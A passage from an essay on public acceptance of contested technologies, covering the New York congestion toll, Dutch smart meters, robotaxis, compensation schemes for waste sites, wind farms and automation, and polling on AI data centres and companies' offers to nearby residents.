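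The city figures for the first two polls come from Streetsblog NYC's *Siena Poll* (2025), and the June result from Siena College (2025). Between December and March, net opinion in the city moved by 31 points, from 24 against to 7 in favour. Across the state it moved by 15. If the city has about 40 per cent of the state's voters, opinion in the rest of the state moved by only about 4 points. The wording changed for everyone, so it probably doesn't explain most of that gap. Experience of the toll might explain more, since city residents were the ones living with it. But President Trump's attempt to end the toll in February may also have rallied a mostly Democratic city behind it.

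Poll results depended on how the question was worded, though. In March 2025 Quinnipiac University (2025) found that city voters opposed the toll by 54 to 41 per cent, but 49 per cent disapproved of Trump's attempt to end it and 45 per cent approved. Some people evidently disliked the toll and still didn't want Washington to scrap it. In a February poll released by the Partnership for New York City, a business group, people who drove into the zone several times a week, who pay the most but also save the most time, backed the toll by 66 to 32 per cent.

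People in the suburbs still opposed the toll by 48 to 30 per cent in March 2025 (NY1, 2025). In October 2026 Mike Lawler, a suburban congressman, was calling it a "cash grab", according to a column by Komanoff (2026). In Massachusetts, which has no such charge, 69 per cent of voters said in June 2026 that they wouldn't pay to drive into central Boston even if there were less traffic. Streetsblog Mass' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026) rightly objects that this measures willingness to pay, not opposition to the policy. Many of those voters may never drive into central Boston.

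### A meter people could refuse

The Dutch government first tried to make smart meters, which automatically send a household's energy readings to the companies, compulsory. A 2008 bill would have put one in every home, with electricity readings every fifteen minutes, and anyone who refused would have risked a fine of up to 17,000 euros or six months in prison. A Tilburg University legal study, commissioned by the consumer association Consumentenbond, concluded that such detailed readings would breach the right to privacy because they reveal when people get up, go out and go on holiday. The lower house had passed the bill, but the Senate refused to in April 2009, and the minister had to rewrite it.

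The version that parliament passed in 2011 let households refuse the meter or accept it with remote reading switched off. Grid companies started on a small scale in 2012 and expanded to a national rollout in 2015. By the early 2020s, more than eight in ten homes had a smart meter, and roughly one household in ten had refused one.

The second smart meter rollout wasn't a trial, since nothing expired. But it isolates what a trial adds to experience, which is the power to refuse. A food label gives shoppers a smaller version of that power. Organised opposition had stopped the first rollout but didn't stop the second. It is hard to say how much the right to refuse contributed, because the new law also addressed the privacy complaint directly by limiting how often companies could read the meters. Uptake is also a poor measure of goodwill. The meter was free and refusing it took more effort than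 letting the installer in, so people who disliked it but didn't bother to object count as acceptances.

The right to refuse a digital meter may be temporary. Dutch governments have since moved towards requiring them, partly because the scheme that lets owners of solar panels offset the power they export ends in 2027, and old meters can't record exports separately. If ministers withdraw the choice, the public reaction will show whether people had come to accept the meters themselves or only an arrangement that let them refuse.

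### Driverless cars

A Dutch household could keep its old meter without affecting its neighbours. Pedestrians in San Francisco can choose not to ride in driverless cars but still have to share the street with them, so consent has to come from the city or the state. In California the state decides, and cities have no veto. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one and serving the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may carry paying passengers.

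In August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let two companies, Cruise and Waymo, run paid services across San Francisco 24 hours a day. City officials objected, and the fire chief complained that the cars obstructed emergency crews. Activists had already been disabling cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about twenty feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the business in December 2024.

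At least after the injury, the permits worked as a staged system should, because the regulator removed one company and let the other, Waymo, continue. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. It was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025, and more than 400,000 across six metropolitan areas by February 2026.

San Franciscans seem to have warmed to the cars. GrowSF, a local political group that favours them, found that support among voters rose from 44 per cent in September 2023 to 67 per cent in July 2025. The first poll came a month after the commission's vote and just before the crash, close to the worst moment for the reputations of both Waymo and Cruise. Nationally the shift was smaller. The motoring organisation AAA found that the share of American drivers afraid of riding in a self-driving car fell from 68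 per cent in early 2023 to 61 per cent in early 2025, when only 13 per cent said they would trust one. The two sets of polls can't be compared directly, because people can be afraid to ride in the cars without wanting them banned, but they do suggest that opinion improved most where people met the cars every day.

Attacks on driverless cars began before mass deployment. In Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo was testing its vans, police recorded at least 21 incidents in about two years up to late 2018. People slashed tyres and threw rocks, and one man pointed a gun at a van's safety driver. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set a Waymo car on fire during Lunar New Year celebrations. In June 2025 protesters burned at least five in Los Angeles during demonstrations against immigration raids. The Los Angeles fires may have had little to do with the technology, since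 a car with no driver is easy to burn. Waymo had about 1,500 cars by then, far more than when it was testing in Chandler, so more attacks wouldn't by themselves mean more hostility, and attacks per mile driven would be a better measure.

Boston and New York have resisted driverless cars earlier in the process. In 2025 Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle, with support from the Teamsters, which represents many professional drivers. That August, New York City allowed Waymo to test a handful of cars with a specialist behind the wheel. Governor Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis in the rest of the state, then dropped the plan in February 2026 for lack of support in the legislature. The objection in both cities is largely about drivers' jobs, and a trial can't remove that objection if the fear is well founded. Passengers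 find out within a few rides whether the car frightens them, but taxi drivers may not find out for years whether it will take their work, and they will learn almost nothing about that from a small pilot.

Places with the longest exposure to driverless cars look more accepting of them, but companies chose those places partly because they were already welcoming. Arizona's governor invited testing by executive order in 2015, whereas New York law required a driver with a hand on the wheel. J.D. Power, a market research firm, found in 2024 that about three-quarters of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in the technology, compared with about a fifth of the general public, but the riders were people who had been willing to try one.

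Waymo's own expansion offers a better test. The company enlarges its service areas piece by piece, and the boundaries often depend more on mapping and depots than on local opinion. Researchers could measure the effect of exposure by surveying people on both sides of a planned boundary before the cars arrive and again a year or two later. To learn whether staging has an effect beyond exposure, they would also need a city where the cars arrived everywhere at once.

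## Sharing the benefits: payments, ownership and compensation

Where a technology really will cost people something, as driverless cars may cost taxi drivers their work, a developer or a government can offer them part of the gains. This benefit-sharing takes four main forms:

- **Cash** goes to individuals or households, sometimes as a discount on their electricity bills.
- **A community fund** pays for shared things, such as a village hall or a nature reserve.
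- **Part-ownership** gives residents shares in a project, and so an income that depends on its success.
- **Compensation for lost work** goes to people whose jobs the technology takes.

In the 1990s two Swiss economists found that an offer of money can lower people's acceptance of a waste site. Simple economics predicts that such an offer can raise acceptance but never lower it. Anyone who would live beside the site for nothing should be at least as willing to do it for 2,500 francs a year, and some of those who refused should change their minds.

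### The Swiss waste survey

In spring 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a small Swiss town near a proposed nuclear waste repository at Wellenberg. When asked, 50.8 per cent said they would allow the repository in their community and 44.9 per cent said they would not. Interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community. The amount was 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 francs per person per year, and the town's median household income was 5,250 francs a month. Acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent, and the size of the offer made no significant difference. In a second survey of 206 residents, described in Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), acceptance fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent.

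Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought that money had displaced civic duty, an effect economists call motivation crowding-out. In their view, residents who had agreed to take the waste because somebody had to were now deciding whether the payment was high enough. The other explanation is that residents took an offer of thousands of francs a year as a sign of danger.

Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, express the civic-duty explanation as a formula. In simplified form, an extra franc changes a person's support in proportion to P + M. P is the ordinary value of the money, which is always positive. M is the change in the satisfaction of doing one's duty, which is zero in the simple theory and negative if money displaces duty. Support falls when the lost satisfaction is larger than P. To include the danger signal, P is multiplied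 by (1 − h), where h is the extra harm, in francs, that a person infers from each franc offered. If an offer of 1,000 francs makes someone expect 1,200 francs of extra harm, h is 1.2 and support falls even though the satisfaction of doing one's duty has not changed.

The explanations lead to different advice. If payment weakens people's sense of duty, a developer should pay the community, or present the payment as thanks. If people take an offer of money as a sign of danger, the developer needs to settle the safety question before mentioning money.

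Respondents always heard the question first without an offer of money and then with one, so the survey did not test an offer made from the start. It also had no control group that heard the question twice without an offer. People who had just said yes may well have wondered what had changed when they heard the question again with money attached. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee reported that 83 per cent of those who turned the money down said they could not be bribed, but an earlier offer might not have looked like a bribe.

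### What the town did when it voted

Wolfenschiessen later voted on a real offer. A 1994 agreement would give the town 3.5 million francs a year for forty years and the canton's electricity company free power worth about the same, according to Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics. The town had roughly 2,000 people, so its share came to about 1,750 francs per resident a year, less than the smallest sum in the survey. Residents approved the agreement that June. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63 per cent agreed to host the company that would run the site and 70 per cent approved the zoning.

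A majority said yes when offered money, although the survey had suggested that only a quarter would. The money went to the town rather than to individuals, which may have kept it from weakening people's sense of duty. The jobs the project brought may also have increased support, and the survey's figure may have been too low.

The canton of Nidwalden had the final say, and 52.5 per cent of its voters rejected the project in June 1995. The developers then proposed only a test gallery, which observers expected to do better. NEI Magazine, a trade journal, reports that 57.5 per cent voted against it, while the host community was again in favour. By February 2011, according to Ballotpedia's *Nidwalden, Switzerland, Nuclear Waste Repository Question (2011)*, 80 per cent of the canton's voters were opposed. The three questions differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a majority of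 the canton's voters were opposed each time, even after sixteen years and the offer of a smaller first step. The cantonal company's free electricity was also a much weaker inducement than cash for a small town.

Swiss waste producers now describe their voluntary payments as recognition of a contribution to a task for society as a whole, and settle the amounts by negotiation, according to swissnuclear's *Settlements and compensation*. In *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?*, a survey commissioned by Nagra, the national waste body, 66 per cent of Swiss people said they would accept a deep repository. But cantons lost their veto in 2005, so voters in the region now chosen cannot show whether they agree in a binding cantonal vote, as Nidwalden's voters did.

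### Randomised offers in Germany and France

Simora and colleagues avoided the ordering problem by giving each person only one version of the question. They asked about 6,600 German households to vote in an imaginary referendum on a new overhead power line in their neighbourhood. One group heard nothing about money. Another heard that the community would receive 100, 250 or 500 euros a year per household, to be spent on nature and landscape as German law requires. A third heard that each household would receive one of these sums directly.

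Without an offer, 66.8 per cent voted yes. The share was 65.5 per cent with a community payment, which is not a significant difference, and 62.6 per cent with a household payment, which is a significant fall. The fall came from the offers of 100 and 250 euros and was not significant at 500 euros. It also disappeared when the researchers left out city dwellers, who are unlikely to live beside a new line.

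Of the people who voted no after an offer, 37 per cent took the payment as a sign of negative consequences, and only 10 per cent said it was too low. Suspicion was about as common after a community offer as after a household offer, yet only household offers lowered support. This suggests that household payments displaced a sense of duty, but the evidence is weak because the researchers asked these questions only of people who had voted no. The size of the drop in support, 4 points in Germany and 26 in the Swiss survey, may be the most useful result.

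French evidence points the other way. *Beyond the Single Binary Choice Format for Eliciting Willingness to Accept* (Fanghella, Fezzi and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2024 survey of 1,949 people living where an energy company was considering wind farms. Respondents learned that the company would see the results and might act on them, so the vote was less hypothetical than the German one. Most then said whether they would vote for a wind farm if the company paid their household a one-off sum, chosen at random between nothing and 15,000 euros.

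The published percentages leave out the people who would refuse a wind farm at any price, who were about a quarter of those who answered in this format. The table's second row counts them as no votes, which gives a rougher but more realistic estimate of how a referendum would go.

| One-off payment per household | €0 | €100 | €1,000 | €15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes votes, leaving out people who refuse at any price (%) | 41.5 | 70.8 | 81.8 | 93.2 |
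| Yes votes, counting them as no (%, approximate) | 31 | 53 | 61 | 70 |

In the French survey, raising the payment from nothing to 100 euros won over more people than raising it from 100 to 15,000 euros. A payment of 100 euros can hardly make up for a spoiled view, so people probably valued it as a gesture. Everyone in that survey had read that the company might compensate households, so those who were then asked to vote for a payment of nothing may have felt snubbed. In the Swiss and German surveys, the comparison group had not heard about money. The French survey therefore shows that offering some money wins more support than offering none once people expect it, which is compatible with the finding that mentioning money can put people off.

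The way a developer asks about compensation also affects how much residents request. When Fanghella and colleagues asked people to name the smallest payment they would accept, only 7 or 8 per cent said they needed nothing, and the median answer was 1,000 euros. A company that starts by asking residents how much they want will probably get a higher figure than one that starts with a modest offer.

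Results for nuclear waste are also split. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2024), in *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, ran a randomised choice experiment and concluded that combining a local referendum with payments could solve the siting problem. But Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about the Yucca Mountain repository and found that willingness to accept it depended on perceived risk to future generations and trust in the Department of Energy. Offers of money did not significantly reduce opposition. In Pennsylvania, a developer promised jobs, cash and guaranteed house prices to any township that volunteered for a radioactive waste site, but none did. Researchers then asked 509 township supervisors how they would vote if the cash were tripled. After allowing for the supervisors'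 belief that more money would win over their neighbours, the larger offer cut their own support by 11 points.

Offers of payment seem to persuade people who already find a project tolerable, but those who think it dangerous or distrust the developer treat the offers as further evidence against the project.

### Funds and shares in wind farms

Wind developers have made more of these offers than anyone else. In Britain, the accepted rate for voluntary payments from onshore wind is 5,000 pounds a year per megawatt, according to Regen's *Unlocking local and community benefit*. The industry body RenewableUK (2025) estimates that these payments total about 75 million pounds a year, most of it in Scotland.

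Benjamin Walker, Bouke Wiersma and Etienne Bailey tested whether such a fund wins support, using an imaginary offshore wind farm near Exmouth in south-west England. They divided 311 people into three groups. One read basic facts about the project, another also read about the benefits to the community, and the third read about those benefits and the common criticism that they amount to bribery. Support was highest among people who read about the benefits without the criticism. A belief that the community would do well out of the project explained the higher support more than any expectation of personal gain or sense that the process was fair.

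Real disputes are more like the third group's situation, because opponents will raise the criticism if the developer does not. Like other survey experiments, this one recorded only first reactions, so it does not show whether a fund still creates goodwill ten years after the turbines start operating.

An offer is easiest to call a bribe when it comes after the site is chosen. From 2009, Danish law required developers to offer at least 20 per cent of the shares in a new onshore project to people living nearby, but developers generally made the offer after choosing the site. Marie Leer Jørgensen, Helle Tegner Anker and Jesper Lassen concluded in 2020 that the scheme did little for local acceptance. Some neighbours saw the offer as a bribe, and the scheme favoured better-off households because buying shares took spare money. Denmark replaced the share offer that year with a yearly bonus for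 near neighbours.

Ownership seems to work better where residents were involved in the project from the beginning. In 2011, Fabian Musall and Onno Kuik compared two towns in Saxony, in eastern Germany. The community owned part of the wind farm in Zschadraß, while a company owned all of the one in Nossen. Residents of Zschadraß were clearly more positive about their turbines. With only two towns, though, the comparison can't rule out that Zschadraß became a part-owner because its residents already liked wind power. Fifteen case studies published between 2010 and 2018 mostly agree that community wind projects meet less opposition, but they don't make clear how much of this is due to the money owners receive and how much to their say in the project.

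### When neighbours get no share

Ontario shows what can happen when people living near wind turbines have no say in the projects and no share of the income. Landowners who leased their fields to developers received rent, while neighbours who saw and heard the turbines usually got nothing. In 2010, 90 per cent of Ontarians supported wind energy in their region, according to Stokes, yet more than 50 groups formed to fight it. She estimates that the Liberals lost about 6,050 votes over turbines in the 2011 election, which left them one seat short of a majority. Most of these votes were lost to other parties, and the same voters did not punish the federal Liberals, who had no part in the policy. The provincial government then stopped approving new turbines.

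Stokes suggests that governments may need to engage residents earlier and, if necessary, require developers to share revenue. She cannot test this with her data, because they contain no group of Ontario towns that received a share.

American evidence suggests that wind farms do not always provoke a backlash from voters. An analysis of congressional elections found that every additional 100 megawatts of wind turbines raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.7 percentage points and cut the Republican share by about 2.1. It found no gain or loss for incumbents as such. Fanghella and colleagues also mention German research by Germeshausen and others, which uses Green Party votes as a proxy for acceptance of wind farms and finds that subsidies raise support.

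Benefit-sharing may explain part of the difference between Ontario and the United States. American turbines often bring property tax revenue to counties and schools, and many counties can refuse the turbines. But American districts are far larger than Ontario's precincts, so district-wide gains could hide the anger of people living within three kilometres of a turbine. Researchers could check this by measuring American votes by precinct.

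### Compensation or slower machines

It is less obvious that money can make up for a displaced worker's lost living than for the quiet and view lost by a wind farm's neighbour. Workers do not seem to think that lost income matters most, although the economic case for slowing automation assumes that it does.

*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), by Aina Gallego, Alexander Kuo and colleagues, reports a survey of Spanish workers. Most respondents thought new technology at work was good, but a minority, concentrated in the jobs most at risk, were worried. Worried workers were hardly more likely than others to want policies that compensate people for technological change, but they were more likely to want policies that slow it. An experiment within the survey had similar results.

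Americans gave similar answers when the Pew Research Center asked them in 2017. If machines could do most human jobs, 85 per cent would favour limiting them to dangerous or unhealthy work, and 60 per cent would favour a guaranteed income. Republicans and Democrats supported the limits almost equally but were nearly 40 points apart on the income. Slowing automation may therefore be easier for the parties to agree on than paying the people it replaces.

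Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik described a factory closure to Americans, varied its cause, and asked what the government should do. Most of the extra demand for action was for import restrictions. Bad management was the only cause that raised support for payments to the workers. People may prefer a measure that prevents job losses because they value the job as well as the wage, and because a later government can cancel the payments.

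Warnings about automation do little on their own to change policy views. *No Rage Against the Machines*, by Baobao Zhang, reports three experiments that told American workers how automation had affected jobs and was likely to affect them. The workers came to see automation as a greater threat, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. Anil Menon and Zhang later ran an experiment closer to the question of pace. In March 2024 they told different groups of Americans that AI able to transform the economy would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates did not significantly raise support for retraining or a basic income.

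All these studies record what people say before they have lost anything. Evidence from votes cast after real job losses is more favourable to compensation. Yotam Margalit compared American counties where foreign competition had closed plants between 1996 and 2004, and found that the job losses reduced the sitting president's vote. From 2000 to 2004 the reduction was smaller where the government had approved more of the displaced workers for retraining and income support. Workers who would not have campaigned for compensation, or their neighbours, still seem to have been less angry after the workers received it. However, areas where officials approved more claims may have differed in other ways.

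In a much longer test, employers on the American Pacific coast agreed in 1960 to put 29 million dollars into a fund over five and a half years, and their dockworkers let them mechanise. The fund paid for early retirement and protected earnings. The ports had a decade of relative peace while cargo handling changed. But in 1971, as shipping containers took over, the dockworkers struck for more than 130 days, partly over who would pack the containers. The payments delayed a confrontation over machines and may also have made it milder.

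Dockworkers on the Atlantic coast have long received royalties on the containers that pass through their ports, which gives them a share of the gains from a technology that removed most of their jobs. These payments did not stop them from opposing further automation. In October 2024 they struck for three days, demanding higher pay and a ban on automation. The contract they approved in 2025 gave them a 62 per cent pay rise over six years and limits on new machinery.

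### Proposals to share the gains from AI

There are many proposals for sharing the wealth AI creates, but little evidence on how the public would receive them. In 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested taxing large companies and land at 2.5 per cent of their value each year, with companies paying in shares, and dividing the proceeds equally among all adults. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those ever reached an appreciable share of the world economy.

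In a 2018 Gallup and Northeastern University poll, 48 per cent of Americans supported a basic income for workers displaced by AI and 52 per cent opposed it. Among supporters, 80 per cent wanted the companies that benefit from AI to pay more tax to fund it.

In an experiment that Altman helped fund, researchers gave 1,000 low-income Americans 1,000 dollars a month for three years and a comparison group 50 dollars a month. David Broockman, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments had little effect on recipients' voting or political views. The payments were not presented as a share of AI's profits, and a permanent dividend for everyone might work differently. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that monthly payments would win a company political goodwill.

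Alaska has paid such a dividend since 1982, from a fund built on oil revenue. When the state asked residents in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, 83 per cent said no. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half. Two years later he abandoned his campaign for re-election, and the winner had promised to restore the full amount. Alaskans were loyal to the dividend, not necessarily to the oil companies, and the state now faces anger whenever it pays less than people expect. An AI dividend could likewise become popular without making people any less hostile to AI.

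## Data centres: what AI companies have offered and how residents responded

AI companies need many data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, to train and run their models. In October 2026 President Trump urged the companies to make their data centres popular by paying nearby residents a "dividend". Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) traces the idea to a think tank that modelled it on Alaska's oil payments. By the time Trump spoke, the companies had been making offers to the public for most of a year, and local opposition had risen throughout.

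### What residents object to

In February 2026, the United States had more than 3,000 data centres in operation and at least 1,500 more in development, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026). Most existing ones are in urban areas, but most new ones are going to rural areas, where few people have lived near one.

Fortune (2026) reports that data centres use about 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, up from 1.9 per cent in 2018, and that the share could reach 12 per cent by 2028. They consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times the 2014 figure. Neighbours also complain about noise.

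Data centres provide few permanent jobs. George Mason University (2026) cites a 2024 review by Virginia's legislative auditors, which found that data centres supported about 74,000 jobs in the state, of which 59,000 were temporary construction jobs. The permanent jobs came to about 50 per site, and contractors held half of them.

Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. This makes projects harder to discuss, because residents may not learn which company is coming until late in the process. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has nearly 200 data centres, zoning rules allowed new ones without a public hearing or the county's approval. *When the Cloud Hits the Ground* (Parker, 2026) describes how residents organised petitions and packed planning meetings until the county board ended the rule in March 2025.

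### A year of polls

A Harvard-MIT poll of 1,000 Americans in November 2025 found that 40 per cent supported a data centre in their area and 32 per cent opposed one (Axios, *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows*). YouGov, which ran that poll, ran another for Caltech researchers in December, and more than 60 per cent were opposed (Clark and Halsey, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*). Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a month, so the wording or the surrounding questions probably explain much of the gap. Most people were barely following the subject at the time (Aton, 2025, *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds*), and weakly held opinions are easy to change. In one poll described by E&E News, opposition rose to almost 60 per cent when respondents were asked to suppose a $50 rise in costs.

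Comparing one pollster's figure with another's is therefore unsafe. Three pollsters asked people about local data centres twice:

| Pollster and place asked about | First poll | Opposed / in favour (%) | Second poll | Opposed / in favour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embold Research, "in their area" | Dec 2025 | 52 / – | May 2026 | 70 / 21 |
| Public First, within 3 miles of home | Jan 2026 | 28 / 37 | Aug 2026 | 41 / 24 |
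| Annenberg, "in their area" | Feb–Mar 2026 | 49 / 21 | June–July 2026 | 61 / 14 |

The Embold figures come from Techstrong IT, the Public First figures from Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, and the last row from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. Opposition rose in every series, by 12 to 18 points. The levels differ partly because more people were neutral in some polls than in others. Among those who took a side in the later polls, 63 per cent were opposed in the Public First poll, 77 per cent in Embold's and 81 per cent in Annenberg's.

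Polls that mention AI in the question also get inconsistent results. In March 2026, Gallup found that 71 per cent opposed an "AI data center", the highest figure of that spring. In May, Ipsos asked about the same thing for the property firm Redfin and found 53 per cent opposed and 34 per cent in favour, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans don’t want an AI data centre next door*.

Specific objections to data centres also became more common. Between January and August, the share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 per cent, according to *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026). The share who thought they were mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30 to 49 per cent. More people were also critical of data centres' effects on local jobs and tax revenue, the industry's best arguments.

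By August, opposition was 75 per cent in Heatmap's poll. Strong opposition had risen from 24 to 61 per cent in a year, according to a round-up in The AI Daily Brief. In November, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose to limit or ban data centres.

Few of these people can be reacting to a data centre next door, because only 8 per cent of people live near one (Fortune, 2026). Most are judging something they expect, and resistance to smoking bans and road charges was also strongest before those measures took effect. The pace of building in any one town therefore explains little of the national rise, although the pace across the country may have brought the subject to public attention.

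### What the companies offered, and when

Late in 2025, Meta began with an advertising campaign about the benefits of data centres to local economies, spending more than $6 million across eight states and Washington, D.C.

Microsoft followed in January 2026 with a five-part plan for the communities where it builds. It promised to pay electricity rates high enough that its data centres would not raise other people's bills, to return more water than it uses, and to train local workers. It also promised to pay local property tax without asking for reductions, and to fund AI training and local charities. OpenAI made a similar promise about energy costs.

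In February, Anthropic made a narrower, more specific pledge. It said it would pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres require, including the costs that utilities would otherwise pass on to households. It also said it would bring new power supplies online and, until they were ready, cover any price increases its demand caused.

In March the Trump administration had the largest technology companies sign a voluntary "ratepayer protection pledge" to secure and pay for their own power. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* describes the pledge as an attempt to ease worries about household bills. Over the following months, Nvidia, Amazon and Google published plans to cut water use.

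Most of these offers addressed electricity bills, which may have been the wrong grievance to start with. In the Harvard-MIT poll, people who expected a data centre to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that this gap fell by about half after controlling for views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. That finding is a little circular, because someone who dislikes data centres will naturally say that one would make the area worse to live in. But it suggests that a company could eliminate its neighbours' electricity bills and still face most of its opponents.

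### Did opposition fall afterwards?

Opposition to data centres rose in all three repeated polls, each of which began before or around the time of the main offers and ended after them. Annenberg ran its first survey in February and March, when Anthropic and the White House made their announcements, and opposition was 12 points higher by the summer.

This does not prove that the offers failed, since opposition might have risen further without them and there is no similar country where companies offered nothing. The public also probably did not know about the offers, which would have limited any goodwill they earned. When the Rainey Center, a policy group, polled voters on the ratepayer pledge, only 9 per cent had heard of the signing.

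After pollsters described the pledge, 56 per cent of respondents supported it, but only 15 per cent thought a voluntary commitment was enough, and 61 per cent wanted Congress to make it law. Indiana's experience gives voters some reason to be cautious even about laws. The state passed an "80/20" rule to make data centres pay most of the costs they create, but Fortune (2025) reports that the first filing under it left other customers paying nearly 40 per cent.

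### The price of support

The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, is the most detailed work on what residents would accept. It surveyed more than 3,200 Americans in June. When asked about a new data centre in their local area "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology", about 65 per cent were opposed and fewer than one in five were in favour. Opponents most often wrote about water, resources and the environment, and supporters about jobs, community and the future.

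The researchers then asked the 2,642 people who had not said they were in favour to imagine that a technology company was negotiating with the local government over a one-off tax rebate for every resident. The median rebate that would make them say they supported the project was $10,000. The median was also $10,000 in households earning less than $75,000 a year, but it was $25,000 in those earning $75,000 to $150,000 and $50,000 in those earning more. Another 22 per cent of non-supporters would accept only sums above $1 million.

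Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which implies a population of 24,000. Heatmap counted at least 20 projects, worth more than $41 billion together, that developers cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 after public opposition. The payments would be large but not impossible, adding about 12 per cent to the cost of an average project on that list, which was about $2 billion.

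If half the non-supporters changed their minds at $10,000, however, about two in five respondents would still not be in support. Those who changed their minds would make up about 41 per cent of all respondents, and adding the 17 per cent or so already in favour would bring support to nearly 60 per cent. Even that may be too high, because it is unclear whether the $10,000 median includes people who said that nothing could buy their support.

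In October, Heatmap's pollsters asked 2,500 registered voters what one-off cash payment they would accept in exchange for a data centre near them, and a majority chose the option that no amount was enough. The median among the rest was again around $10,000, so an offer of that size would satisfy roughly a quarter of voters at most. (The average was $146,000, because some people typed in $999,999, the highest figure the survey allowed.) The drop from three-fifths in June to a quarter in October may reflect hardening opinion, or it may equally reflect the difference between a tax rebate that the local government negotiates for everyone and cash from a developer.

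NorthPoint, which is developing an Amazon-linked project in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, proposed payments of $10,000 to residents, who compared the offer to a bribe. People in the Swiss waste survey made the same complaint about money from their own government.

A second UVA study looked at investment instead of cash, to find out which kinds of investment the public would prefer. The researchers measured people's views before and after randomly assigning them to one of four conditions. This design is stronger than asking people for a price because it compares how much different offers change their views. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes the design but does not give the size of any effect.

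### The building or the industry

People may oppose data centres for reasons that no local offer could address. Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, reports a UVA experiment that randomly assigned each of 809 adults to consider one of four facilities within ten miles of their home: a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Participants were therefore not ranking the facilities against each other.

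People in the UVA groups liked warehouses best and landfills least, and preferred the nuclear plant to the data centre. Gallup's March survey found the same order, with opposition to a local reactor 18 points lower than to a local data centre. The agreement matters because each UVA group had only about 200 people, so differences of less than ten percentage points could easily be chance. The published account ranks the projects but doesn't give the size of the differences.

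Willingness to accept a facility depended largely on whether people thought their own town or city would gain. They expected the data centre to bring less to their area than any of the other three facilities. It was also the only one whose expected benefits grew with distance, from low locally to highest for the country as a whole. A third of those who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, all of them favourably. Only 15 per cent of those who considered the data centre did so, and a fifth of those were sceptical. People also rated data centre developers as the most willing of the four builders to break promises or harm the community to get ahead.

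The researchers conclude that people who judge a data centre are judging the AI industry as a whole. *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (Kutner, 2026) quotes one of them, Maura Austin, as saying that people are "channeling that resistance into data centers". Much of their evidence has a simpler explanation, which is that people think a data centre gives a town little in return for its land, water and power. Someone could hold that view with no opinion about AI. The researchers randomly assigned the facility each person considered, but not what each person believed about its developer, so the link between distrust and rejection is only a correlation, as in most of the mining studies.

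Annenberg's surveys also count against the UVA reading. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while views of AI stayed about the same. In the summer 39 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 42 per cent in the spring, a difference within the margin of error. People who used AI often were much less likely to view it negatively than people who never did (29 against 54 per cent). Yet 60 per cent of heavy users opposed a local data centre, almost the same as the 64 per cent of non-users. According to the rival claim, familiarity with AI should produce acceptance, but it made little difference to opposition to data centres.

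Both findings can be true if people are about as uneasy about AI as before but now have a new way to express it. Most people have no say in how a company trains its models, but they can go to a zoning hearing. In NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution similarly describes people who feel they have lost control over the technology.

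### Rules instead of money

If some of the opposition to data centres is opposition to AI, rules on AI should reduce it, even though they do nothing about water or noise. A June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, supports this. When the data centre came with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent wanted to keep it out and 21 per cent would allow it. With safety guardrails, 38 per cent wanted to keep it out and 47 per cent would allow it.

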